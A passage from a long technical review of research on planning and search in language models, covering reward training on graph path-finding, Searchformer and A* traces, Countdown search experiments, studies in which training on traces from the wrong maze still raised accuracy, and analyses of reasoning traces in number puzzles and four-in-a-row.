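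Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a random graph of 100 nodes, in which each possible edge had a 15% chance of existing. The model was a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained it on about 20% of the reachable pairs of nodes, with ten example paths for each pair, and tested it on the rest. After an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, they either continued fine-tuning on the same examples or switched to policy gradient. Accuracy on the test pairs kept falling with continued fine-tuning but rose, at least for a while, with policy gradient.

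Policy gradient had one advantage in this comparison. The fine-tuned model was trained repeatedly on the same ten paths per pair, while the policy-gradient model had an unlimited supply of new paths, checked by a program. Theorem 4.1 implies that fine-tuning on the correct new paths as the model produced them would have worked just as well. The experiment therefore supports the claim that fresh, checked data help, but it doesn't show that reward is better than imitation.

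### Loss of diversity

Policy gradient also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues proved that, once every attempt succeeds, further training makes the model's choices less varied on average (Theorem 4.3), even though all its options by then earn the same reward.

The cause is chance. Suppose the model at C chooses D and E equally often, and both always lead to G. In a batch of four attempts, D comes up three times. Training on these attempts raises the score of D and lowers that of E. With a fairly large step size (0.5), the model now chooses D 73% of the time. The next batch will probably contain more Ds than Es, and nothing in the training moves the probabilities back toward equality. As E becomes rarer, it is rewarded less often. In the long run the model tends to settle on one option, and which one is largely a matter of luck.

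In the experiment, policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and stayed there. As training continued, the researchers sampled 100 attempts per pair and counted the distinct correct paths. The count fell until the model produced only one path for each pair. This does no harm on problems the model has already mastered, because one valid plan is enough, but accuracy on the test pairs eventually declined too. Less variety also reduces the benefit of giving a model many attempts at a problem, which matters in the dispute over whether reasoning models can solve any problems their base models cannot.

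The usual remedy is a KL term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. It penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength set by a number λ. Theorem 4.4 gives the result when training settles. Any option that keeps a probability above zero satisfies

q(k) ∝ q_base(k) · exp(p(k) / λ)

where q(k) is the trained model's probability of moving to k, q_base(k) is the base model's, and p(k) is the chance that a path through k turns out to be valid. If two options are equally good, their ratio stays as it was in the base model. So the 75% and 25% for D and E would remain, where plain policy gradient would eventually drop one of them.

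The KL term can also preserve a base model's poor choices. Suppose the base model moves to D 90% of the time and to F 10% of the time, but a path through D succeeds only half the time, while one through F always succeeds. With λ = 1, the trained model chooses F only 15% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it chooses F 94% of the time. A strong KL term is therefore better suited to a base model that already chooses well, because it limits how far training can change the model's choices.

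A further experiment shows both effects. The problems for training by reward included some pairs that the model had not seen during fine-tuning. With λ = 0 or λ = 0.0001, the model learned these new pairs much better than with stronger penalties. With λ = 0, however, it gradually forgot older pairs that were no longer in its training set, so λ = 0.0001 gave the best balance.

### Q-learning and rewards for single steps

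Wang and colleagues also analyze Q-learning, a method known from game-playing programs and seldom used for language models. It teaches the model to estimate the value of each possible step, instead of making successful attempts more likely. The value of a step is its immediate reward plus the value of the best step that can follow it.

This fails when the model is rewarded only for a completely correct path. The value of moving from C to D depends on what the model can do from D, and not on whether the graph has an edge from C to D, so an illegal jump to D gets the same value as a legal move. Theorem 5.1 shows that, for a given target, every step except the final one ends up with the same value, which leaves the model no basis for choosing. In the experiment, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs.

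Rewards for single steps solve the problem. The model gets 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 whenever it moves between nodes that have no edge between them. If training keeps trying every possible step often enough, the values settle as follows (Theorem 5.2), here for a model standing at C with target G:

| Next node | Edge from C? | Leads to G? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, E or F | yes | yes | 1 |
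| A dead end next to C | yes | no | 0 |
| H | no | yes | 0 |
| A dead end elsewhere | no | no | −1 |

All three good steps have the same value, so training doesn't push the model to drop any of them. Wang and colleagues report that this version did significantly better than policy gradient on the test pairs and kept its outputs varied. It also worked when an older copy of the model made the attempts, which basic policy gradient doesn't allow. But it learned more slowly when training included pairs that were new to the model.

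The step rewards help the model a good deal, because the program that assigns them has to know every edge of the graph. Such rewards are realistic for planning, where VAL can check every action, but less so for free-form reasoning, as DeepSeek found.

The scheme also can't distinguish good moves from bad ones in Blocksworld. The hand can undo any move, so every arrangement can be reached from every other. The column "Leads to G?" would be "yes" in every row, and every legal move would have a value of 1, including moves away from the goal. A model that followed these values would move blocks around until it reached the goal by chance. The hand-written method in *ALPINE* has the same weakness, because "move to a neighbor from which the target can still be reached" excludes no legal move in Blocksworld. To plan efficiently, a model would also need to know how far each arrangement is from the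 goal.

In their 2025 Blocksworld experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on 50,000 paths covering all pairs of the 73 arrangements. They held out no pairs, so the experiment did not test the model on unseen pairs. They measured how well the model's internal numbers matched the true table of neighbors. Supervised fine-tuning missed some edges that were rare in the data, while policy gradient captured more of them and Q-learning nearly all. However, *ALPINE* had reported an almost perfect match on the same graph with ordinary next-token training, so the gap between methods may depend on details of the data. The result concerns knowledge of which moves are legal and doesn't show that training by reward let the model solve more Blocksworld problems.

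### How far the path-finding results reach

o1 works under very different conditions. The small transformers spend all their training on one graph and store it in their internal numbers, and the test asks for new routes through the same graph. A PlanBench prompt states the rules and the starting position, and in the disguised versions it does so in words that the model has never seen used that way. *ALPINE* lists finding paths in new graphs described in the prompt as a subject for future work, together with chain of thought and backtracking.

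The path-finding models write no reasoning trace. They output each node immediately, and any wrong node counts as an error, so they cannot consider a step and then retract it. The theory also excludes such reasoning, because it assumes that the next node depends only on the target and the current node, while a model that reasons in writing has to use what it wrote earlier. The results therefore compare training by reward with training by imitation, but they do not show whether long reasoning traces help. Wang and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind o1's planning "remain unclear".

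The theory does fit the result of Belcamino and colleagues. Their language model also wrote plans without reasoning first, and after training by reward it still scored zero outside its training domains. If reward works by collecting new successes in the domains where a model practices, we have no reason to expect it to help in a domain where the model neither practices nor succeeds. But the theory covers only routes through a single graph, so it cannot explain why R1's training in other subjects seems to have improved its planning.

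Theorem 4.1 applies more broadly than the others because its proof doesn't depend on the graph. If a model writes a long trace and then a plan, and only valid plans earn a reward of 1, policy gradient still amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the successful attempts, including their traces. Training would reinforce those traces whether they contained a search, a careful record of the blocks or a remembered recipe.

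## Experiments with small models trained on records of search

Researchers can't easily tell what the reasoning traces of a model such as R1 contribute to its answers. The traces run to many pages of informal English, in which "wait" has no fixed meaning, and outsiders don't have R1's training data. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on step-by-step records of a search program's work. Each line of a record describes one specific operation, so another program can check every step the model writes.

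### How a search becomes text

Most of these experiments use A\* ("A-star"), an algorithm from 1968 that finds shortest paths. A\* keeps an open list of places it has discovered but not yet examined, and a closed list of places it has examined. It gives each place n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number from n to the goal. In a maze, the usual estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between n and the goal, ignoring walls. At each turn, A\* takes the place with the lowest score from the open list, moves it to the closed list and adds its undiscovered neighbors to the open list. Because the maze estimate is never too high, A\* has found a shortest path by the time it takes the goal from the open list.

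In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) turned this process into text. Their smallest example is a 3-by-3 maze with the start in column 0, row 2, the goal in column 1, row 0, and a wall in column 1, row 2. "Create" adds a cell to the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. The two numbers after the cell's position are g and h.

| Line of the trace | What A\* is doing |
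|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Lists the start, with no steps taken and at least three to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Examines the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Lists its only free neighbor |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Examines that neighbor |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Lists a cell that scores 2 + 1 = 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Lists another cell that scores 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie and examines one of them |
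| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Lists the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Examines the goal and stops |

The plan comes next: 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0. Cell 1 1 is still on the open list at the end, and A\* would have explored it if the other route had failed. Backtracking appears in the notation only as a "close" line for a cell away from the last one closed.

### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained some transformers to read a maze and write the plan, and others to write the A\* trace before the plan. Including the trace makes the output 10 to 100 times longer, which gives a model far more chances to make a mistake. The models that wrote traces still did better, especially with 100,000 or fewer training mazes, and the smallest of them beat a much larger model trained only on plans. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the trace-writing models reproduced the A\* trace, which ran to thousands of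 tokens, without a single wrong token. At least when trained only on one long procedure, a transformer can therefore keep an accurate record throughout it, which GPT-4 could not do.

The advantage was smaller in Sokoban. These are the results on 200 new puzzles:

| Training data | Parameters | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Traces and plans | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
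| Traces and plans, then three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Plans only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Traces and plans | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Plans only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

At 175 million parameters, training on search traces did not raise the share of puzzles solved, and only made the plans more likely to be as short as possible. With enough parameters and examples, a model can evidently learn to solve many Sokoban puzzles without writing out a search.

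The "rounds of shortening" in the table turned the original model into what Lehnert and colleagues call Searchformer. In each round, the model wrote 32 traces for each training puzzle. The researchers took the shortest trace that ended in a shortest plan, replaced the original trace with it if it was shorter, and fine-tuned the model on the new collection. After three rounds, the model's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. The training that produced R1 also had a model learn from its own successful attempts, but on a larger scale.

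Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the model discovered a more efficient way to search. Kambhampati and colleagues call that claim questionable, because A\* is provably optimal. However, a program with a better estimate h can examine fewer places than this version of A\* did, and a network might learn such an estimate. But the selection rule was based only on the plan and the length of the trace, so a model could also have met it by leaving out steps that a real search would need.

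### Learning from dead ends

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training on searches that fail helps a model. It used Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a very small example, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search program first multiplies 2 by 5, which leaves 3 and 10. These make 13 or 7, so the program returns to the beginning and multiplies 2 by 3. That leaves 5 and 6, which make 11 or 1. The program returns once more, adds 2 and 3, and then adds 5 and 5 to reach 10. The written record includes all of these steps, whereas a record of the solution has only the last two additions.

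Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers per problem. They recorded 500,000 runs of 12 simple search programs and trained a transformer with 250 million parameters on the records, although only 57% of the runs had reached the target. They trained a second model of the same size on 500,000 correct solutions that included no searching. The model trained on search records solved 51.3% of new problems, and the model trained on correct solutions solved 25.7%.

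The scoring favored the first model. It could try one combination after another, and its answer counted as correct if a solution appeared anywhere in what it wrote, while the second model had a single guess. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more tries. The maze experiments at Meta suggest that extra tries don't explain all of it. In one test, Lehnert and colleagues gave both kinds of model 64 attempts per maze, and the models that wrote traces still did better.

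Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own correct runs, which raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short runs raised it by about 6. The improved models solved some 36% of 10,000 training problems that had gone unsolved in the original records. However, each record came from only one of the 12 programs, and another of the 12 might have solved the same problem. The evidence that the models went beyond what they had imitated is that they solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 programs could solve.

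A model can write mostly legal steps and still reach the wrong answer. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes a model trained on A\* traces for a similar number game. In one set of results, 93.6% of its arithmetic steps were legal but only 25.2% of its final answers were right. In another, the figures were 96.4% and 71.1%. Models can also have trouble deciding when to abandon a line of search. According to *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), transformers that learn from complete search records often make different decisions about the same position depending on how the search arrived there, even though the right decision depends only on the position. The models had learned a rule that fitted the histories in their training data, and it became less accurate when the history was missing.

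### The "four habits" study

The models described so far learned to search from examples of searches that researchers gave them. R1-Zero had no such examples, yet its traces developed what looks like checking and backtracking. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied the conditions under which this happens in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two ordinary language models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, by reward on Countdown in the same way. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

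The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to search the traces for four habits: working backward from the goal, setting subgoals, verification and backtracking. Suppose the task is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A model working backward might start from the fact that 32 is 8 times 4, which leaves the subgoal of making 8 from the other three numbers (30 − 25 + 3). Verification means comparing a result with what is needed, and backtracking means dropping an attempt that has failed. Qwen showed all four habits before any training by reward, and its jump in accuracy, from about step 30, coincided with more verification and backtracking. Llama hardly showed the four habits at any point.

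To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models before the reward stage, a step they call priming. The examples were Countdown traces written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each set showing a chosen mix of habits. With traces that included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen had. When all four habits were present, training by reward strengthened verification and backtracking, while the other two faded. But when Llama's priming examples contained an empty trace, or placeholder tokens of the same length as the real traces, its score stayed at 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

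Priming with traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones. The content of the traces could still matter, because even the wrong ones were attempts at the problem they accompanied, and an unsuccessful search through several combinations can contain only correct arithmetic. Llama needed the routine of trying, checking and trying again. The reward stage could then select the attempts in which that routine succeeded.

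Because the examples were all about Countdown, they may have taught Llama the game itself. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues prepared 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rich in the four habits, and a control set with hardly any of them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same format, so that Qwen's style alone couldn't explain a difference in results. After training by reward, Llama again caught up with Qwen when it had been given the first set, but improved little when it had been given the control set.

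These results partly explain where a reasoning model's ability comes from. The reward can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, so two models can respond very differently to identical training because of the text they were trained on earlier. Counting a model's habits by their wording can also be misleading. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "this product is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. Counting only the verbal checks would have made it seem to be checking less.

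### Choosing where to look in an unknown tree

In Countdown, a model has to do arithmetic, keep track of the remaining numbers and decide what to try next. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the decision about what to try next by having a model search a tree it couldn't see. At each turn, the model chose a position to visit, and a program returned the positions branching from it, along with a rough estimate of how promising the visited position was.

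Kim and colleagues proved that a three-layer transformer can exactly follow a sensible search rule, which is to visit the unexplored position whose parent had the best estimate. The first layer marks the positions already visited. The second finds the unexplored ones and attaches to each its parent's estimate, and the third picks the position with the highest estimate. Their construction for more elaborate rules, which work down from the root each time as AlphaGo's search did, uses 12 layers. Like the theorems on written steps, the proofs don't show that training would find these solutions.

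The researchers therefore also trained eight-layer transformers to imitate several search rules on trees with 126 positions below the root and a limit of 50 visits. The models matched the success rates of the rules they imitated. They made nearly the same choices as the simpler rules, but their choices differed considerably from those of the elaborate rules, even where the success rates matched. Some of that difference is harmless, since several orders of visiting can be equally good, but equal success rates are weak evidence that a model runs the same procedure as the rule it imitates. On problems harder than those in training, the models did well only when the increase in difficulty was modest.

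The off-the-shelf language model Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, did about as well at the task as choosing an unexplored position at random, and did worse in its thinking mode. In another test, the model had to find its way from one academic paper to a target paper through a network of related ones. It succeeded in 26% of runs, and fine-tuning on records of successful search methods raised this to 50%. Qwen3-8B's training in reasoning had not given it a general ability to divide its effort among alternatives. The leading models of 2026 may well be different.

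### Traces from the wrong maze

The best evidence against taking traces at face value comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also produced PlanBench. The paper again uses mazes and A\*, but adds a program that checks the trace as well as the plan. The program follows the trace line by line, keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace at the first mistake, such as entering a wall, closing a cell that was never on the open list, or giving a plan that doesn't match the search.

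The researchers trained models from random initial weights, using the design of Qwen2.5's half-billion-parameter model. They reduced the vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. The mazes measured 30 by 30 cells. The researchers trained some models on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes with no loops, so there is exactly one route between any two cells. They trained others on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls, like those in the Searchformer study.

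For the main experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the training problems. Each maze kept its correct plan, but the trace before it now described a search through another maze, with a different start and goal. They compared models trained on these swapped traces with models trained on correct traces and models trained on plans alone. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type for which each model wrote a valid plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

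| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

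(Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops either, though the second kind has longer corridors. A drunkard's walk carves out open caves.)

The swapped models beat the correct-trace models in nearly every column, and by more than 30 points in two of them, even though none of their traces passed the checker. A second training run from different random starting values gave 86.8% for swapped traces and 64.9% for correct ones on random walls, so luck doesn't explain the result. Any benefit the swapped models got from their traces cannot have come from writing out a search of the maze they were given.

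Models trained only on correct traces also produced some correct plans with invalid traces. On Wilson mazes, more than 97% of the correct plans had valid traces, close to what one would expect of a model that follows A\*. On random walls the share was 81%. In a separate experiment on Wilson mazes of graded difficulty, the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 88% on mazes like those in training to 52% on the hardest ones, while the share of plans that were correct fell from 68% to 16%. Valmeekam and colleagues also found many correct plans with invalid traces when they ran Meta's original maze models through a checker.

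Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either one alone. With smaller training sets of 50,000 mazes, accuracy dropped when the researchers swapped some of the traces, then recovered as they swapped nearly all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained only on swapped traces can learn to ignore their content when it writes the plan, and one trained only on correct traces can learn to rely on it, but a model trained on a mixture can't reliably learn to do either.

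### Effects of reward on the traces

Reasoning models learn by reward, so Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their maze models with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Here each model is tested on the kind of maze it trained on:

| Original training | Correct plans before | Correct plans after | Valid traces among correct plans, before | Valid traces among correct plans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
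| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy rose in every row, but in the third row the traces also became much less reliable. GRPO scored only the plan, much as R1's training did, so it did not penalize traces that broke the rules of A\*.

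An invalid trace may still be useful, however. The fall in the third row came mainly from one type of mistake. The share of answers whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. A model makes that error if it leaves out a single "create" line, and the checker then rejects the trace just as it would reject one from another maze. Rewarding the model may have taught it to skip lines it didn't need, much as the shortening rounds did for Searchformer. We can't tell from the published counts whether the omissions were harmless or the search had broken down.

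Valmeekam and colleagues also question whether a longer trace means that a model is working on a harder problem. They measured a maze's difficulty by the length of the trace that A\* produces for it. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, the correlation between this measure and the length of the model's own trace was practically zero (0.008) across all the test mazes. They conclude that trace length is largely unrelated to difficulty.

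The model's trace length followed difficulty only on familiar kinds of problem. On unfamiliar ones, it mostly reflected the model's failure to find a solution. On new Wilson mazes, trace length rose almost perfectly in step with difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The relation disappeared on grids with random walls, but the model solved none of those, so every trace came from a failed attempt. A more telling test used 100 grids with the start and the goal in open space, where A\* has very little to do. The model solved only five, and in many cases it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. A long trace from a reasoning model therefore may not mean that the problem is hard.

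### Why a wrong trace might help

Training with search traces from the wrong mazes raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, and nobody has fully explained why. The traces may help during training because each one, whichever maze it belongs to, contains thousands of examples of which cells are neighbors and how distances add up. A model trained on plans alone sees far fewer. Alternatively, the traces may help while the model answers, if the network uses the extra token positions to work out the route internally while it writes something unrelated. A simple test would be to train a model on swapped traces and then make it answer without writing one, but the published tables don't report this test.

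The placeholder tokens in the Countdown study did not improve results, which is evidence against the idea that any extra text helps. The Countdown and maze experiments differ in many ways, but a swapped trace contains much information about mazes in general, while placeholders contain no information about Countdown.

It is also unclear whether the result extends to models that already know language. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A\* traces written as English sentences:

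| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the main experiment, but the table supports nearly the opposite reading. Training on swapped traces worked no better than training on plans alone for four of the five maze types, and on the fifth both scored below 1%. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types, by 23 points on depth-first mazes. The researchers emphasize the comparison with the model before fine-tuning, which shows only that fine-tuning helps. They note that Qwen3-8B may already have met maze problems in its earlier training. That would explain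 why it needed no traces on the easier types, but not why correct traces did so much better than swapped ones on depth-first mazes.

### Longer chains of calculation

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, suggests where the limit lies. The team trained models with 124 million parameters on computer-generated school mathematics. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and the number of salivary glands per manatee equals the number of manatees per marsh. The question is how many organs there are in a marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. The steps in the trace are 3 + 18 = 21 manatees per marsh, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. Later steps use earlier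 results, and a program can check whether every step uses the right quantities.

Models trained on traces swapped between problems still answered 82% of ordinary test questions correctly, but short problems raised this average. The models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven, and 20% of those with fifteen, the longest length in training. On problems with 20 or more operations, they scored about 17%, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. Models trained on correct traces solved 98.8% of problems with fifteen operations and 58% of those with 23.

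The theory of written steps predicts this pattern, since a trace from another problem doesn't contain the intermediate results that a long chain needs. The maze models may have avoided this limit because a maze plan, unlike the single number that answers a school problem, is itself a long series of written steps, so the model can work out the route as it writes.

Puduppully and colleagues tried a milder kind of damage, shuffling 10% of the tokens in the sentences of the training traces. None of the resulting model's traces passed the validity check, but its accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, to 60.1% on the longest problems. With 30% shuffled, it fell to 27.8%. A lightly scrambled trace still contains most of the numbers, so a strict validity check can reject text that remains useful. Even with clean training data, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid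 traces. In more than half of these traces, the format and arithmetic were right and the only error was using the wrong quantities, which a casual reader would probably miss.

The study also weakens one earlier argument that such models plan. Other researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities that the question requires, as if they had worked out in advance what they would need. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained models on correct traces with unnecessary steps, the models wrote unnecessary steps too, so models that leave out such steps may just be copying their training examples.

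### The case against calling traces "thinking"

Drawing on findings like these, Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that researchers stop looking for human-readable meaning in the text a model writes before its answer, and that anyone who needs to trust the answer check the answer itself. They suggest that, for a given problem, some extra text placed after the question may make the model more likely to solve it, and that training by reward teaches the model to produce that text. Like the strings of gibberish that people use to get past a chatbot's safety rules, such text can work without making sense to a reader.

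Part of their concern is about users. In an experiment by members of the group, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, when they saw the reasoning trace or a summary of it. In another, traces from R1 were the most useful for training smaller models but the hardest for readers to follow. Both findings are good reasons not to treat a trace as an explanation, even if the model depends on its content.

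Their claim about mechanism is weaker than the rhetoric around it. They say only that traces don't necessarily have an interpretable meaning, and that any meaning may be a coincidence inherited from the training data. The swapped-trace experiments establish for mazes that traces don't need an interpretable meaning. But the experiments don't show that the traces of R1 or o1 are like the swapped ones, because nobody trained those models to write about the wrong problem. R1-Zero's traces came from its own attempts at each question, and if useful intermediate results made success more likely, the reward would have favored traces that contained them.

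Kambhampati and colleagues also write that no theory connects the meaning of the intermediate text to the final answer. The theorems on written steps provide such a connection for long chains of calculation, but they concern what a transformer can do, and a trained model may have found another way. The school mathematics results are more direct evidence of a connection, because accuracy on long problems collapsed once the traces no longer contained the right values.

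The position paper also argues that DeepSeek made R1-Zero worse by retraining it on readable English. DeepSeek's AIME scores support this only for the first stage of the retraining. The finished R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero.

Experiments with small models cannot show whether a large reasoning model relies on its written record of the blocks when it solves a Blocksworld problem. The model may need to read the positions back, or it may write them down but work out the plan internally. The second possibility is most plausible for short problems, such as most of those in PlanBench. It is less plausible for plans of hundreds of actions, although there the finished part of the plan can also serve as a record. Researchers have begun to test large models directly by changing what is in their traces.

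## Experiments that read and edit reasoning traces

When a model writes "let me try another approach", it may be abandoning a failed attempt or repeating a phrase common in its training text. Some researchers turn the traces of large models into diagrams and measure how orderly the search is. Others delete or falsify part of a trace and check whether the model's answer changes. Most of this work uses number puzzles, board games and mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about Blocksworld.

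### How orderly the written search is

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls a search systematic if it reaches a solution, every step is legal, and every step either leads toward the solution or helps rule out an alternative. The paper argues that reasoning models fall short of this standard and wander instead.

One task was to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, for instance as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). One model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, as if it had never tried it. Another alternated between two expressions 90 times until it ran out of tokens. On other tasks, models skipped some possibilities or returned to the wrong point after a dead end. The models had to write their steps in a fixed notation that a program could check, and this unfamiliar format may have caused some of the errors.

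A model that overlooks possibilities can still do well on small problems. Lu and colleagues imagine a tree with d two-way choices, in which m of the endpoints are solutions. If q is the chance that the model doesn't overlook a branch at a given choice, its chance of finding a solution is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95, this gives:

| Choices (d) | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
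| 5 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |

With ten solutions, the model appears almost perfect up to 20 choices, although it is equally error-prone throughout. The formula assumes that the model finds or misses each solution independently. Solutions on the same branch would be missed together, so having several helps less than the formula predicts. Blocksworld problems usually have many valid plans, so a model can score well on small ones even if its search is disorderly.

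*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) measured what models do between the question and the answer. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a list of jumps showing the order in which the model visited those solutions. Each jump is a calculation, a verification or a backtracking step. When the task was to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to (3 − 11/11) × 12 and stopped. xAI's Grok 3 Mini found the same solution and checked it. DeepSeek-R1 also tried combinations that came to 31 and 26, and backtracked each time. All three models gave the correct answer, so their scores alone would not show the difference.

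One of the six *ReJump* measures is jump distance, the number of branches in the tree between one attempted solution and the next. In this puzzle, combining four numbers takes three operations, so two attempts are 2 branches apart if they differ only in the last operation, 4 if they share only the first, and 6 if they share none. Traces with longer jumps were more often right on this puzzle. Zeng and colleagues had Alibaba's QwQ-32B answer each problem three times and kept the answer whose trace had the longest average jumps. This gave 82% accuracy, compared with 76% for a majority vote.

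R1 and QwQ-32B solved more of these puzzles than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, their counterparts without reasoning training. Each attempt within a trace was about as likely to succeed as it was without that training, and the gain came from making more attempts and more varied ones. On a puzzle where trial and error helps, this supports the explanation that the trace contains a search. The reasoning models also repeated earlier attempts more often, which fits the complaint by Lu and colleagues.

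Training by reward does not always increase search. When Zeng and colleagues trained a small model on the number puzzle, its jumps grew longer. When they trained another on competition mathematics, where a problem usually has only one or two workable approaches, its jumps grew shorter and more of its attempts succeeded. A model rewarded for solving Blocksworld problems might likewise learn to follow the table-first procedure more reliably, without searching more.

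### Search trees from four-in-a-row

A trace can contain a search that has no influence on the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested for this with four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The game is much less common online than chess, so models have less to memorize about it, and psychologists have already studied how people plan in it.

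Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games, in which every pair met four times. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5, the companies reveal only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, all from 2025 or earlier, which produced 9,696 readable traces.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree. The tree lists every first move considered by the model that wrote the trace, the replies it expected to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. To check this step, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the hand-drawn ones for 98.6% of the traces and matched them exactly for 75%. Most of the others differed only slightly.

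Models that wrote larger trees won more games. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher of two levels of reasoning effort. Nothing else differed, so the extra reasoning evidently improved its play.

Chen and colleagues then separated breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, from depth, the number of moves it looked ahead, counting both players' moves. Win rate rose with breadth. After the researchers accounted for breadth, depth had no detectable relation to winning. But breadth and depth tended to rise together, and with only 14 models the researchers can't rule out a modest benefit from depth.

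The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves. Earlier research on the same game estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with better players looking further. The two figures are not strictly comparable because psychologists inferred the human depth from the moves people chose, while Chen and colleagues counted only the lookahead that the models wrote down.

### Minimax and short-sighted choices

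Game-playing programs commonly look ahead using a rule called minimax. The program scores the positions at the ends of its search tree and works backward, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score and its opponent will choose the one with the lowest.

Suppose a player considers two moves, P and Q. Judged right after the move, P scores 6 and Q scores 4. The opponent has two replies to P, leading to positions that score 5 and −8, and two replies to Q, leading to positions that score 3 and 2. The opponent would answer P with the reply that leads to −8. The worst outcome after Q is 2, so minimax chooses Q.

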